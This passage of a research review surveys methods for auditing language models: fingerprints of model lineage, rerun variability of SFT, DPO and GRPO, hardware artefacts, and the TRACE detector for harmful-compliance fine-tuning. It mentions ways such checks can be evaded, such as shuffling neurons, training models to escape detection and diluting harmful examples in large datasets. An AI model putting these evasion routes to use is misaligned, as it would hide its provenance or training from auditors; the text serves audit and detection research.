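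Even if a common recipe explains the FNF scores, the part responsible may be unimportant, such as the tokenizer. The formulas assume that both models divide a passage into the same number of tokens. This is usually true within a model family but often false across families, and misaligned time courses will correlate poorly however similar the training was. To separate the effect of the data from that of the tokenizer, a researcher could train two models of different sizes from separate random weights on the same data, then train a second such pair with the same tokenizer but different data for each model. If only the first pair matched, the data would be responsible.

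An FNF score cannot yet distinguish copied weights from similar training data. Solar-10.7B contains copied weights and scores 0.57 against its source. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen1.5-7B score 0.58 against each other, perhaps without any copying. An auditor who obtained 0.57 for an unknown model could reasonably suspect some connection, but would not know which of the two explained it.

### Wiring and activity of attention heads

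Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, measured both structural and functional connectivity, with attention heads in place of brain regions. Their structural measure is a fuller version of the simple one given earlier. Every head has four weight matrices, known as query (Q), key (K), value (V) and output (O). The product W_OV = W_V W_O describes what the head writes into the running list, and W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ describes how it decides which tokens to attend to. An early head A can influence a later head B by three routes, through B's queries, keys or values:

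- SC_Q = ‖W_OV(A) · W_QK(B)‖
- SC_K = ‖W_OV(A) · W_QK(B)ᵀ‖
- SC_V = ‖W_OV(A) · W_OV(B)‖

The total connection from A to B is the sum of the three.

Functional connectivity here is the correlation between the sizes of what two heads add to the running list, measured across every token of a fixed sample of text. All the heads in a layer read the same list, which by itself tends to make their activity rise and fall together. The main version of the measure therefore removes the part of each head's activity that follows the overall size of the list. Brain imaging has a similar step, subtracting the average signal of the whole brain, and both steps risk removing real signal.

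Li and colleagues checked whether their measurements reflected training or only the network's design. They used GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model with 144 heads, because earlier researchers had worked out what 26 of its heads do. These 26 heads play seven distinct roles in completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Li and colleagues sorted all the heads into communities by functional connectivity alone, then measured how well the communities matched the seven roles on a scale from 0 to 1. The agreement was 0.37 or 0.41, depending on the version of functional connectivity, compared with 0.05 in a copy of the network with random weights. Shuffling the role labels in the trained model gave about 0.17 on average, so the match was partial but well above chance. Training must have produced the organisation that the communities reflect.

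A model's design also affects its functional connectivity. In Llama-3.1-8B, each group of four attention heads shares one set of key and value matrices. Functional connectivity between heads in the same layer was about twice as strong within these groups (0.36) as between them (0.18). A difference in connectivity between two models may therefore come from training, design or both.

The comparison closest to an audit is between GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, a model from the research group EleutherAI. Both have 12 layers of 12 heads. Li and colleagues gave them the same text and calculated how well structural connectivity predicts functional connectivity at different depths. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation was 0.20 in both the middle and the last third. In Pythia-160M, it was 0.40 in the first third and −0.07 in the last. Over the whole network, the correlation was close to zero in both models,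 so the overall figure alone would not have shown the difference.

Li and colleagues' conclusion that the training recipes are the main source of the difference is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it. The two models differ in their training text, tokenizer, optimiser, training schedule, method of encoding token positions and initial random weights. Any of these differences, alone or in combination, could have changed the profile. There is also only one model for each recipe, so nobody knows how much the profile would vary if EleutherAI trained Pythia again with a new random seed. If it would vary widely, the difference between the two models may have little to do with the recipes.

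Position encoding is a particular concern because it is part of a network's design, not its training. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, while Pythia rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Llama-3.1-8B also uses rotation, and its profile, like Pythia's, falls with depth, from 0.17 in the first third to 0.10 in the second and 0.01 in the last. Three models are far too few to establish a pattern, but an auditor could easily mistake an effect of position encoding for a signature of the training data. Li and colleagues leave the effects of individual training choices to future work.

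### The shape of the weights

A method that needs neither text nor activity comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*. For each weight matrix W, they compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of the factors by which W stretches inputs in different directions. They put the n eigenvalues in ascending order, λ₁ to λₙ, and summarise the upper half by a formula called the Hill estimator:

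α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λₙ₋ᵢ₊₁ / λₙ₋ₖ), with the sum running from i = 1 to k, and k = n/2.

For a matrix with eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, k is 2, so the formula divides 8 and 4 by 2. The logarithms of the ratios add up to 2.08, and α is 1 + 2/2.08, or 1.96. If the eigenvalues were 1, 2, 8 and 32, α would be 1.48. A lower α means that the largest eigenvalues are larger relative to the rest. In an untrained network, α is high and almost uniform across layers. Training lowers it by different amounts at different depths.

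The formula for α uses only the ratios of eigenvalues, so multiplying the whole matrix by a constant does not change α. Reordering the neurons or rotating the matrix leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. In symbols, if W′ = cPWQ, where c is a positive number and P and Q are rotations or reorderings, every eigenvalue is multiplied by c² and α stays the same. The owner of a copied model therefore cannot change this signature with these simple disguises.

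Most transformers have seven types of weight matrix in each layer, so a model with 32 layers has a signature of 224 α values. To compare two models, Zhang and colleagues calculate Spearman's correlation between their α values across the layers for each type of matrix, then average the seven results. They tested this on 128 models derived from eight base models, assigning each to the base model with the most similar signature, and got 126 right (98.44 per cent). They used their largest collection, of 499 models, to predict benchmark scores from the signature instead.

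As in the early brain studies, the right answer was always among the candidates. The scores also overlap, so no single threshold could accept all the related models and reject all the unrelated ones. LLaMA-7B, Meta's first-generation model, counts as unrelated to Llama-2-7B, yet the two score 0.92. The merged model scores only 0.80 to 0.87 against the models it was made from, and Llama-2 scores 0.89 against a copy of itself with half the weights removed.

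This false match may reflect how the models were trained. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared the same two Meta models weight by weight and found a similarity of only 1.5 per cent, about the same as for other independently trained models. They therefore seem to share no weights, but the same company designed and trained both. OpenLLaMA, which another group trained with the same architecture, scores only 0.72 against Llama-2 on the spectral signature. Perhaps something in how Meta trains its models gives them a similar profile across the layers. However, this is only one pair of models, and a rival spectral method that Zhang and colleagues tested does not show the same pattern. It gives LLaMA-7B 0.94, OpenLLaMA 0.91 and an early Qwen model 0.89.

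The signature is much less promising as evidence about post-training, which changes it very little. Zhang and colleagues found that the signature settles after about 16,000 steps of pre-training. Models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama-2 still scored between 0.97 and 0.99 against Llama-2. Three models trained by different reinforcement-learning algorithms, including GRPO, scored 0.99 against their own starting models. This stability does make the signature good evidence of a model's lineage.

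Later training does leave some trace. Among the descendants of Llama-2, models based on CodeLlama, Meta's programming model, form a separate cluster from those fine-tuned to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that post-training changes the signature in a structured way. But all the models in the CodeLlama cluster inherited CodeLlama's weights, so the cluster may reflect the single long training run they share. To show that training on code changes the signature in a recognisable way, researchers would need several models, each trained on code separately.

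The signature might also help explain why two sizes of Qwen are similar. Zhang and colleagues developed a way to match the layers of models with different depths and tried it on a related pair, Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. The best match skipped layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model, which agrees with earlier work that matched the layers by their activity. A similar result for the two Qwen models would suggest that Alibaba made the smaller one by cutting down the larger. If no such match appeared, a shared recipe would become a more likely explanation.

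### What remains after further training

Zeng and colleagues' method, HuRef, joins all of a model's weights into one long vector and measures the cosine similarity between two such vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Ten models built on LLaMA-7B scored between 0.995 and 0.999, and four independent models scored below 0.02. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a model with an added penalty for keeping its vector in the original direction, its performance soon fell to the level of guessing. Shuffling the neurons defeats the comparison without hurting performance, so they also devised a second version, which multiplies certain matrices together to cancel out the shuffling.

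Tang and colleagues' trajectory fingerprint instead follows each text through the layers. At every layer, it records how much the layer changes the list of numbers for the last token relative to the list's size, how that change differs from the previous layer's, and how far the list has moved in total from where it started. By comparing these records and applying a threshold of 0.5, Tang's group correctly classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models. The unrelated pairs included the different sizes of Qwen2.5, so whatever these models have in common did not raise them above the threshold. The group also tested the method on models deliberately trained to escape detection, a harder problem than ordinary fine-tuning.

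The table shows how differently further training affects each method's scores for four models built on Llama-2. The FNF scores compare each model with Llama-2's chat version, and the others compare it with the base model.

| Model | Tokens of further training | FNF | Cosine similarity of weights | Trajectory fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 370 million | 0.60 | 0.999 | above 0.999 |
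| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.96 | 0.93 | above 0.999 |
| CodeLlama | 500 billion | 0.92 | 0.53 | above 0.999 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.83 | 0.51 | above 0.999 |

The trajectory fingerprint is almost identical for all four models, whether the developer continued training on 370 million tokens or 700 billion, and whether the data was conversations or mathematics. It is excellent for tracing a model's lineage, but it can't distinguish between these amounts and types of further training.

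FNF does vary, but not with the amount or kind of training. Vicuna has the lowest score even though it had by far the least training. Vicuna and Llama-2-chat are both chatbots, yet the score of Llemma, a model for mathematics, is closer to Llama-2-chat's than Vicuna's is.

The cosine similarity of the weights comes closest to measuring the training regime, since it falls as the amount of training grows. But it would give only a rough estimate, because other settings, such as the learning rate, must also affect how far the weights move. In the same experiment by Tang and colleagues, a financial model scored 0.9980 after 5 million tokens of further training, slightly lower than the 0.9996 of a mathematical model trained on 1.8 billion. The second version of HuRef fell below 0.02 for both CodeLlama and Llemma, so it would have missed their true origin.

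### Similar models without a common origin

An older method, *REEF* (2024), is an example of a test that responds to features most good language models share. It records two models' activations on the same texts, calculates how similar the texts are to one another within each model, and compares the two patterns of similarity using a statistic called centred kernel alignment (CKA).

Tang and colleagues found two problems with this. CKA is biased upwards when there are few texts and many neurons. With 200 texts and 8,192 neurons, it gave 0.976 for two sets of random numbers. A corrected formula reduced this to 0.001. But the correction did not help much with real models. In a test of 14 models, unrelated ones still scored 0.65 on average. This similarity comes largely from training. In the comparison of seven models described above, replacing the trained weights with random ones lowered the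 average from 0.69 to 0.46. Models that learn to predict similar text apparently represent it in similar ways, whoever trains them.

In tests by Tang's group, REEF wrongly classified every unrelated pair as related at its usual threshold of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, obtained REEF scores of only 0.13 to 0.18 for models unrelated to Llama-2, so the typical score for unrelated models varies greatly with the models and the set-up. REEF works better for ranking possible source models. In a test with 34 models described in *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), it ranked the right source first in 15 of 22 searches and among the top three in 21. An auditor could use REEF to shortlist possible sources, but not to decide whether any of them was the actual source.

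Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SeedPrints* that REEF, HuRef and similar methods track training data and settings rather than a model's origin. They found that the methods could not recognise a model's origin early in training, and that continued training on very different text could make them give wrong results. This shows that the choice of data can change a model's signature, but not that anyone could infer the data from the signature.

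Tong's group looked for a signature that comes from a model's random starting weights rather than from its training. Training weakens this signature but does not remove it. To compare two models, they feed each one random inputs instead of text and find the output positions with the lowest average values. They then check whether the outputs at the positions both models share put the random inputs in a similar order. In one experiment, they trained models from four different random seeds with the same procedure and data order. Each trained model matched its own starting weights (p < 0.01 in every test), while models from different seeds did not match one another.

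The method could tell these models apart even though they had the same training regime. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could also distinguish text from models trained on the same data with the same objective when only the starting weights or only the data order differed. The effects of starting weights and data order are both part of the rerun band that an auditor has to allow for when comparing released models.

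## Experiments that repeat the same training run

Developers rarely release two models that differ only in their random seed, so comparisons of released models cannot show how wide the rerun band is. To measure it, researchers have to train the same starting model several times and change only the seed, which determines, for example, the order of the data and the initial values of a LoRA adapter. These reruns correspond to the repeat scans that neuroscientists use to calculate the ICC.

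Benchmark scores also vary when a training run is repeated. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that reran one fine-tuning recipe, changing only the seed. The variation between runs was about twice as large as the sampling error that benchmark reports usually quote. Until then, the project had been comparing recipes as if a second run of each would give the same score.

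### A graph of features that are active together

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured rerun bands for three kinds of post-training. All the runs started from Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, and trained it to write function calls, which are commands that other software can carry out. The SFT runs used 900 example answers, the DPO runs used 398 pairs of answers, and most GRPO runs rewarded only correct calls. SFT and DPO trained LoRA adapters of rank 16, while GRPO updated all the weights.

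Their measure is a form of functional connectivity, but it connects features instead of neurons or attention heads. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Some entries respond to something recognisable, such as digits or pieces of web code. The dictionaries in this experiment have 32,768 features per layer and allow 50 to be active at a time. Chen's group ran the model on 500 passages of general text and recorded the active features at the last token, in layers 14 and 22. The connection between feature i in layer 14 and feature j in layer 22 has the strength

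w(i, j) = (1/500) × Σ (activity of i × activity of j),

where the sum runs over the passages and counts only the 2,000 largest products in each. If two features have activities of 3 and 2 on 50 of the passages, and at least one of them is silent on the rest, the strength is 0.6. Unlike a correlation, this measure favours features that are active often and strongly. The 10,000 strongest of about a billion possible connections become the edges of the graph.

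The distance between two graphs A and B depends on how many edges they share:

D = 1 − (edges in both A and B) / (edges in A or B).

If the graphs share 9,700 of their 10,000 edges, they have 10,300 distinct edges between them, and D is 1 − 9,700/10,300, or about 0.058. The researchers used the same dictionaries, trained on the base model, for every version of the model, so a given edge refers to the same two features in every graph.

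### Three kinds of post-training and their reruns

SFT runs that differ only in their seed produce models 0.034 to 0.038 apart, while the distance from the base model to the SFT models is 0.057 to 0.061. The distance between reruns is more than half the distance from the base, so anyone who compared the base with a single SFT model would have attributed much chance variation to SFT. Still, every SFT model is further from the base than any two reruns are from each other.

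| Model and recipe | Distance between reruns | Distance from the base model | Runs outside the rerun band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT with LoRA, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT of all weights, 29 steps | 0.095–0.126 | 0.308–0.319 | 4 of 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT with LoRA | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO with LoRA, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
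| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO with LoRA, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO with LoRA, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO of all weights, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

These distances also imply that the SFT runs changed mostly the same connections. Each run differs from the base in about 610 edges, counting both losses and gains, while two runs differ from each other in only about 360. Two runs must therefore share about 430 of their 610 changes, or 70 per cent. The overlap would be 50 per cent if the base were only as far from the runs as they are from each other.

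The SFT result also appeared on Llama-3.1-8B with a different type of dictionary, where the smallest distance from the base was 1.7 times the largest distance between reruns. Four other ways of comparing the models, two of which use no dictionary, also put every SFT run on Qwen outside its band. A dictionary of random directions detected SFT about as well as the trained one, although that test used reruns of GRPO for comparison.

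The trained dictionary does help to describe the change. Chen and colleagues examined the edges that are present in the base model and all the GRPO models but missing from the SFT model. A single feature in layer 22 received 63 per cent of the weight on those edges. It responds to numbers, spaces and markup, and is active on most tokens. When the researchers removed the features that feed it, the effect on it was at least as strong in the SFT model as in the base, so SFT apparently changed the features' joint activity but not their causal influence. This seems to count against the explanation that SFT taught the model to give less weight to boilerplate.

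DPO's results are so close to the edge of its band that small chance differences decide which side a run falls on. Its distance from the base hardly grows between 12 and 60 steps, and the number of runs outside the band goes from three to one and back to three. None of four further 29-step runs, which also shuffled the data differently each time, fell outside.

The measured effect of GRPO is indistinguishable from the variation between its reruns, although the training clearly worked, raising accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling problems from 53 per cent to about 89 per cent. The range of variation is wider than it should be because it combines runs of different lengths and one with a modified reward, and this makes small effects harder to detect. GRPO may also have made a small change common to all its runs. The result therefore means only that this measurement did not detect GRPO.

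The results also depend on the choice of text. When Chen's group repeated the measurement on function-calling prompts, which resemble the training data, the distances between GRPO reruns varied about 25 times as much as on general text, and even SFT no longer stood out from them. An auditor who chose test texts close to the suspected training data could therefore miss a signature that is detectable on ordinary text.

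### What a given number of reruns can prove

The first SFT model that Chen and colleagues examined lies 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between reruns. Under a normal distribution, such a result would almost never occur by chance, but the standard deviation comes from only six distances among four runs. These distances are also not independent, since each run appears in three of them.

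Chen and colleagues prove a limit on what the ranking of the distances can establish without further assumptions. Suppose that SFT changes the graph no more than rerunning SFT does. The base model would then be like one more rerun, and only chance would distinguish it from the k actual reruns. Call a model the odd one out if it is further from every other model than any two of the others are from each other. Two models, A and C, cannot both be the odd one out. Take any third model, G. If A were the odd one out, A would be further from G than C is. If C were, C would be further from G than A is. Both cannot be true. At most one of the k + 1 models is therefore the odd one out, and each has the same chance of being it, so the probability that it is the base is at most

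p = 1/(k + 1).

With k = 4, the limit is 1/5, or 0.2, however far the base is from the reruns. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.05 takes 19 reruns. Chen's group later trained 20 SFT runs, and all 20 were further from the base than any two were from each other, which gives p ≤ 1/21, or just under 0.05. The band also widened, from 0.034–0.038 to 0.030–0.039. The range from four runs had understated how much the recipe varies, as ranges from small samples usually do.

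The size of the gap is still evidence, because a gap this large would be surprising under any plausible distribution of distances. The gap also appeared in a second model. The proof shows only that a guarantee without an assumed distribution requires more runs, however large the gap is.

The argument treats the base as if it were another rerun, which is a weak assumption because every run started from it. The assumption suits an audit better, because if a developer's claim is true, its model is one more run of the claimed recipe. An auditor who trained 19 further runs could reject the claim at the 0.05 level if the developer's model were the odd one out among the 20.

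Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. At 29 steps, the four SFT runs are 0.057 to 0.061 from the base and the four DPO runs are 0.032 to 0.036, so the ranges do not overlap. Of the 70 ways to choose four runs out of eight, only two (the four highest and the four lowest) separate the runs completely. If the recipes had the same effect, the probability of complete separation would be at most 2/70, or about 0.03. Chen and colleagues calculated this after seeing the result, which weakens the evidence a little, but the gap between the ranges is five times as wide as either range.

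The cause of the gap is less certain. The learning rate for SFT was ten times that for DPO, and a higher learning rate usually changes a model's weights more. The SFT runs also had more data and used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter during training. The experiment therefore shows a difference between two complete training setups, and the training objective may not be the cause.

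### Measurements that looked like signatures

Several of the patterns that Chen and colleagues examined could easily be mistaken for effects of training. One is the concentration of incoming weight in a few features. The 1 per cent of active layer-22 features with the most incoming weight receive 42.9 per cent of the total in the first GRPO model and 42.7 per cent in the base model, so the concentration was already there before reinforcement learning. It is also far above chance, since shuffling the weights among the edges of the base graph lowers the share to about 33 per cent. An auditor with only the final weights could not compare the two models, and might well credit the concentration to reinforcement learning.

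A second pattern was an apparent "scaling law", in which concentration rose steeply with model size. One cause was that the 8B model's dictionary has twice as many features as the 1.7B model's. The calculation used the top 1 per cent of the whole dictionary, which is about 655 features for the 8B model and 328 for the 1.7B model, and more features naturally receive more of the weight. When the calculation uses only active features, concentration falls slightly with size, from 42.7 per cent to 35.2 per cent.

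Rounding produced another false result. An early draft reported that SFT differed from the reruns by 30.7 standard deviations on a second measure of similarity. The similarities were stored to only four decimal places, and those for the 15 pairs of reruns had only three distinct values, so the standard deviation was smaller than the rounding step. Chen and colleagues withdrew the figure and now score a measure only if its variation between reruns exceeds the precision of the stored numbers.

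The hardware effect is the most troublesome for auditors. After submitting the paper, the group found that the base model's graph changed when they rebuilt it on another type of GPU, the chip that runs the model. The weights, code and text were the same, yet the two graphs were 0.037 apart, about as far apart as the graphs of two separate SFT runs. Rebuilding a graph on its original type of GPU reproduced it exactly. The graphs probably differ because different GPUs round intermediate results differently, which changes the order of edges close to the 10,000-edge cut-off. Graphs from two types of GPU can therefore differ partly because of the hardware, just as brain scans from two hospitals can differ partly because of the scanners.

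This hardware effect had already produced a false finding. In the first version of the paper, no DPO runs fell outside the band at 12 steps, two did at 29 and four did at 60, which looked like a signature that grew with training. But the base model's graph came from one type of GPU and the DPO runs' graphs came from others. When the group rebuilt every graph on the same type, the counts became three, one and three, and the group withdrew its conclusion. The SFT result survived because it was much larger than the hardware effect. An auditor would have to build the graphs of the suspect model, the base and all the reruns on one type of GPU.

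Hardware can also affect training itself. Chen and colleagues trained one DPO model twice on the same machine with the same seed and batches of data. The runs matched exactly for five steps and then diverged. An auditor who knows a developer's seed may therefore be unable to reproduce the model, and the rerun band includes some variation that the seed does not control.

### Ten seeds under each of three objectives

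Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, compared training objectives more directly, though in much smaller models. They were studying how adults learn an artificial language with 13 basic words, and trained two-layer transformers on the same language to compare with brain scans. Some models learned to predict the next token. Others learned to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, either with the right answers supplied or by reinforcement learning from a reward. For each of the three objectives, they trained ten models from different random weights.

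Yang's group measured how differently a model represents each pair of sentences, then correlated these differences between models, much as REEF does. This measure captures how a model arranges sentences rather than how its parts connect, but it is relevant to the same question about reruns. Models trained on prediction had an average correlation of 0.71 with one another in both layers. The averages were 0.76 and 0.78 for models trained on right answers, and 0.73 and 0.70 for models trained on rewards. The correlation between a prediction model and a right-answer model was only 0.08. That figure comes from one model of each kind, but it is so far below the others that a different pair of seeds would probably not change the conclusion.

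The objective may not explain the whole difference, because the prediction models were trained only on grammatical sentences, while the right-answer models were also trained on ungrammatical ones. Training a network to sort sentences into two classes also strongly encourages it to separate those classes internally, while training it to predict the next word does not. Comparing the right-answer models with the reward models would be a harder test, since both learned the same judgement but by different methods, much as SFT and reinforcement learning are often used to teach the same behaviour in post-training. Yang and colleagues do not report how similar those two kinds of model are to each other.

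A model trained on prediction and right answers together had an intermediate organisation, which correlated with the prediction model's at about 0.3 and with the right-answer model's at 0.36 in the first layer and 0.54 in the second. Commercial models also go through several kinds of training. If their objectives mix in a similar way, an auditor would often find that a model partly resembles several reference models but closely matches none.

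Reproducibility depended heavily on what the researchers measured. For each model, Yang's group also mapped the brain areas whose activity resembled the model's representations. The maps from different prediction models correlated at about 0.86, while those from right-answer models correlated at only 0.11 to 0.13, even though the right-answer models were very similar internally. The resemblance to brain activity was significant for all ten prediction models, four of the ten right-answer models and none of the reward models. A researcher with one right-answer model could therefore have reported either a positive or a negative result, depending on the seed. An auditor needs a rerun band for the exact signature in use, not one borrowed from a related measurement.

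### Repeated runs in other networks

Work on image recognition shows that where the measurement is taken also matters. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares how closely networks trained by different learning rules, with five seeds for each, match activity in parts of the human visual system. In the earliest visual areas, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.001 to 0.006, while untrained networks and those trained by the standard method differed by 0.031. The learning rules ranked in the same order there for every seed. In a later area that responds to whole objects, most of the learning rules' ranges across seeds overlapped. Uncertainty from the choice of images was much larger than the variation between seeds, so more training runs alone would not have settled that comparison.

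Wu, He and Songdechakraiwut (2025), in *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes*, came closer to the methods of brain research. They correlated the activity of neurons in small image classifiers after each pass through the training data and tracked how the correlations changed. They trained 20 networks at each of several levels of noise in the training images. This many reruns could be used to test whether connectivity reveals how noisy a network's training data was, but Wu and colleagues aimed instead to recognise when a network had finished learning and stop the training.

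Reruns can also change similar sets of weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, trained two models with the same recipe but different seeds, and counted a weight as changed if it moved by more than a tiny amount. Each run changed about 37 per cent of the weights. Of the weights that one run changed, the other also changed about 61 per cent, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance.

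However, that overlap is not specific to one training recipe. It was also above chance when the training data or even the reinforcement-learning algorithm differed, so part of it probably comes from the base model. Mukherjee and colleagues did find that methods differ greatly in how many weights they change. In the released models they examined, reinforcement learning and preference optimisation left at least 68.5 per cent of weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. But they attribute this mainly to how closely the training data resembles the model's own outputs. SFT on selected answers from the model itself also changed relatively few weights. An auditor who inferred reinforcement learning because few weights had changed could therefore be wrong about the method, even if the training data did resemble the model's outputs.

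### From a repeatable mark to a named recipe

The SFT runs by Chen and colleagues show that a recipe can leave the same mark every time, but the distances they measured are not specific enough to identify the recipe. With the same data, learning rate and number of steps, SFT of all the weights moved the graph about five times as far as SFT with LoRA, a much larger difference than the one between SFT and DPO. A distance of 0.06 from the base might come from SFT with LoRA, DPO with a higher learning rate, or a very short run of full SFT.

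The mark may come from the narrow training data rather than from SFT in general. All 900 training examples were about function calling, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on a narrow subject leaves a recognisable bias in a model's activations. In that work, mixing general text into the training data largely removed the bias. The experiment did not include SFT on a broad range of subjects, so it cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

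Two recent projects asked an AI model to name a network's training from its weights. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Anthropic's Claude received the weights of four small networks that had learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. Claude was told the training method and had to name each game without a list of candidates. It was right in all five attempts for Pong, all five for Freeway and four of five for Breakout, but it did not reliably identify the fourth game. It could work out which parts of the console's memory a network relied on and then recall which game uses them. Claude did identify training from weights here, but there was only one network per game, so nobody knows whether it would recognise a Pong network trained from a different random seed.

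*Mixed Signals* (2026) reports the opposite result for small networks that analyse recordings of the brain and heart. No AI model could tell what these networks had learned to do. The best model was right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent on control networks not trained on any task. Claude Opus usually recognised the dataset from the electrode layout and sampling rate, then named the best-known task for that dataset, regardless of the weights. A model's architecture or documentation could mislead an auditor in the same way.

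It is also unclear how far results from small models and short runs apply to commercial ones. Chen and colleagues looked at Tulu 3, a series of models built on Llama-3.1-8B with a public checkpoint after each stage of post-training. SFT moved the graph by 0.33 and DPO by a further 0.20. DPO's effect was barely distinguishable from rerun noise in the small experiment, but it was large in Tulu 3, probably because DPO updated all the weights and used 271,000 pairs of answers instead of 398. The two final reinforcement-learning runs moved the graph by 0.04 and 0.09, and the resulting graphs were 0.10 apart.

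Tulu 3 has only one public checkpoint for SFT and one for DPO, so neither stage has a rerun band. Chen and colleagues estimate that repeating the DPO stage two or three times would take tens of GPU-hours, more than the roughly 35 they used for their main experiments. That is affordable for an 8B model, but 19 reruns of even one stage could be very expensive for the largest commercial models. An auditor would also need the developer's data and training code.

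## Experiments that read the training objective from weight changes

An auditor who has both the base model and the final model but cannot repeat the developer's training run can try comparing ΔW, the difference between the two models' weights, with the differences that known kinds of training produce. This takes less compute than repeating the run.

### A score for harmful fine-tuning

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, introduced TRACE, a method that looks for signs that someone used SFT to make a model comply with harmful requests. The auditor first trains three reference banks from the same base model. In the harmful-compliance bank, the example answers comply with harmful requests, and in the safety bank, they refuse them. The third bank teaches ordinary useful skills in conversation, mathematics and programming.

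TRACE measures the similarity of two models' weight changes by their inner product:

K(i, j) = Σ (change of a weight in model i × change of the same weight in model j),

where the sum runs over all the weights examined. The result is large and positive if the two training runs pushed the same weights in the same directions, and near zero if the changes are unrelated. Bao's group examined the query and value matrices of the attention heads, which were the only ones their LoRA adapters altered.

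The average change in each bank serves as its prototype. Call the prototypes C (harmful compliance), S (safety) and B (ordinary usefulness). TRACE combines the two harmless ones into N = (S + B)/2. It then looks for two numbers, γ_C and γ_N, neither of them negative, that bring γ_C × C + γ_N × N as close as possible to the suspect model's ΔW. The score is

s = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

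For example, in a model with only three weights, C could be (2, 0, 0), S (0, 4, 0) and B (0, 0, 4), so N = (0, 2, 2). Suppose the suspect model's weights have changed by (1, 4, 2). Since C and N do not overlap, each coefficient is the prototype's inner product with the suspect's change, divided by the prototype's inner product with itself. This gives γ_C = 2/4 = 0.5 and γ_N = 12/8 = 1.5, so the score is 0.5/2 = 0.25. A change of (2, 8, 4), twice as large in the same direction, would also score 0.25. The fit leaves a remainder of (0, 1, −1), which does not affect the score.

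In tests on Qwen3-14B, models trained without harmful examples scored 0.10 on average, and models trained only on harmful examples scored 0.85, so a score of 0.25 does not mean that a quarter of the training examples were harmful.

### How closely the score follows the training data

In their main experiment, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo families. Each training set had 100 examples, and the share of harmful examples took 19 values from 0 to 100 per cent. They trained ten models per base at each share, for a total of 760. Spearman's correlation between the harmful share and the score was between 0.986 and 0.992, depending on the base. These correlations already include the variation within the rerun band, because each share was run ten times.

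Models trained on more harmful answers had also seen more harmful questions, so the score might have reflected the subject of the questions. To rule this out, the researchers trained pairs of models on the same questions in the same order, with the same seed and settings. The two models in each pair differed only in their training answers to the harmful questions, which taught one to comply and the other to refuse. TRACE gave the compliant models higher scores, with an AUC of 0.988.

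The table shows how the AUC depends on the harmful share.

| Harmful share | TRACE, against harmless training | TRACE, against matched refusals | Size of ΔW alone, against harmless training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | 0.843 | 0.500 |
| 2% | 0.843 | 0.955 | 0.513 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.605 |
| 10% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.665 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.963 |

TRACE did better than chance even when only one of 100 training examples was harmful. The share of harmful examples matters more than their number. When Bao's group varied the size of the training set, the share alone accounted for 92 to 97 per cent of the variation in scores, and the number alone for 61 to 76 per cent. A developer who mixed 100 harmful examples into 100,000 ordinary ones would therefore probably be much harder to catch than one who mixed them into 1,000.

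The method also worked on larger and more varied training sets. With the original references and 10,000 examples from 13 sources, up to 10 per cent of them harmful, the correlation was 0.979 for Llama and 0.992 for Qwen.

An auditor needs few reference models. One per objective was enough for a correlation of at least 0.92. Four per objective gave nearly the same scores as the full bank of 16 for Llama and Mistral, and eight did so for Qwen and OLMo. The auditor doesn't need the developer's training data either. On models trained with new data that shared no questions with the reference models' data, TRACE had an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.73 for the best of five rival detectors.

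That comparison probably makes TRACE look better than it is. Some of the other methods were built for different purposes, and the researchers had to adapt or reconstruct them. The test on new data also included no models with a share of harmful training data between 0 and 5 per cent, where detection is hardest. TRACE's AUC was lower, at 0.911, in a test on models trained with the same kind of data as the references.

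### Conditions on the result

TRACE requires a trusted base model, because a developer could change every entry of ΔW by supplying a false one. It also requires references trained from that same base. The tests covered only SFT, on models with up to 32 billion weights. Bao and colleagues leave reinforcement learning and multi-stage post-training to future work.

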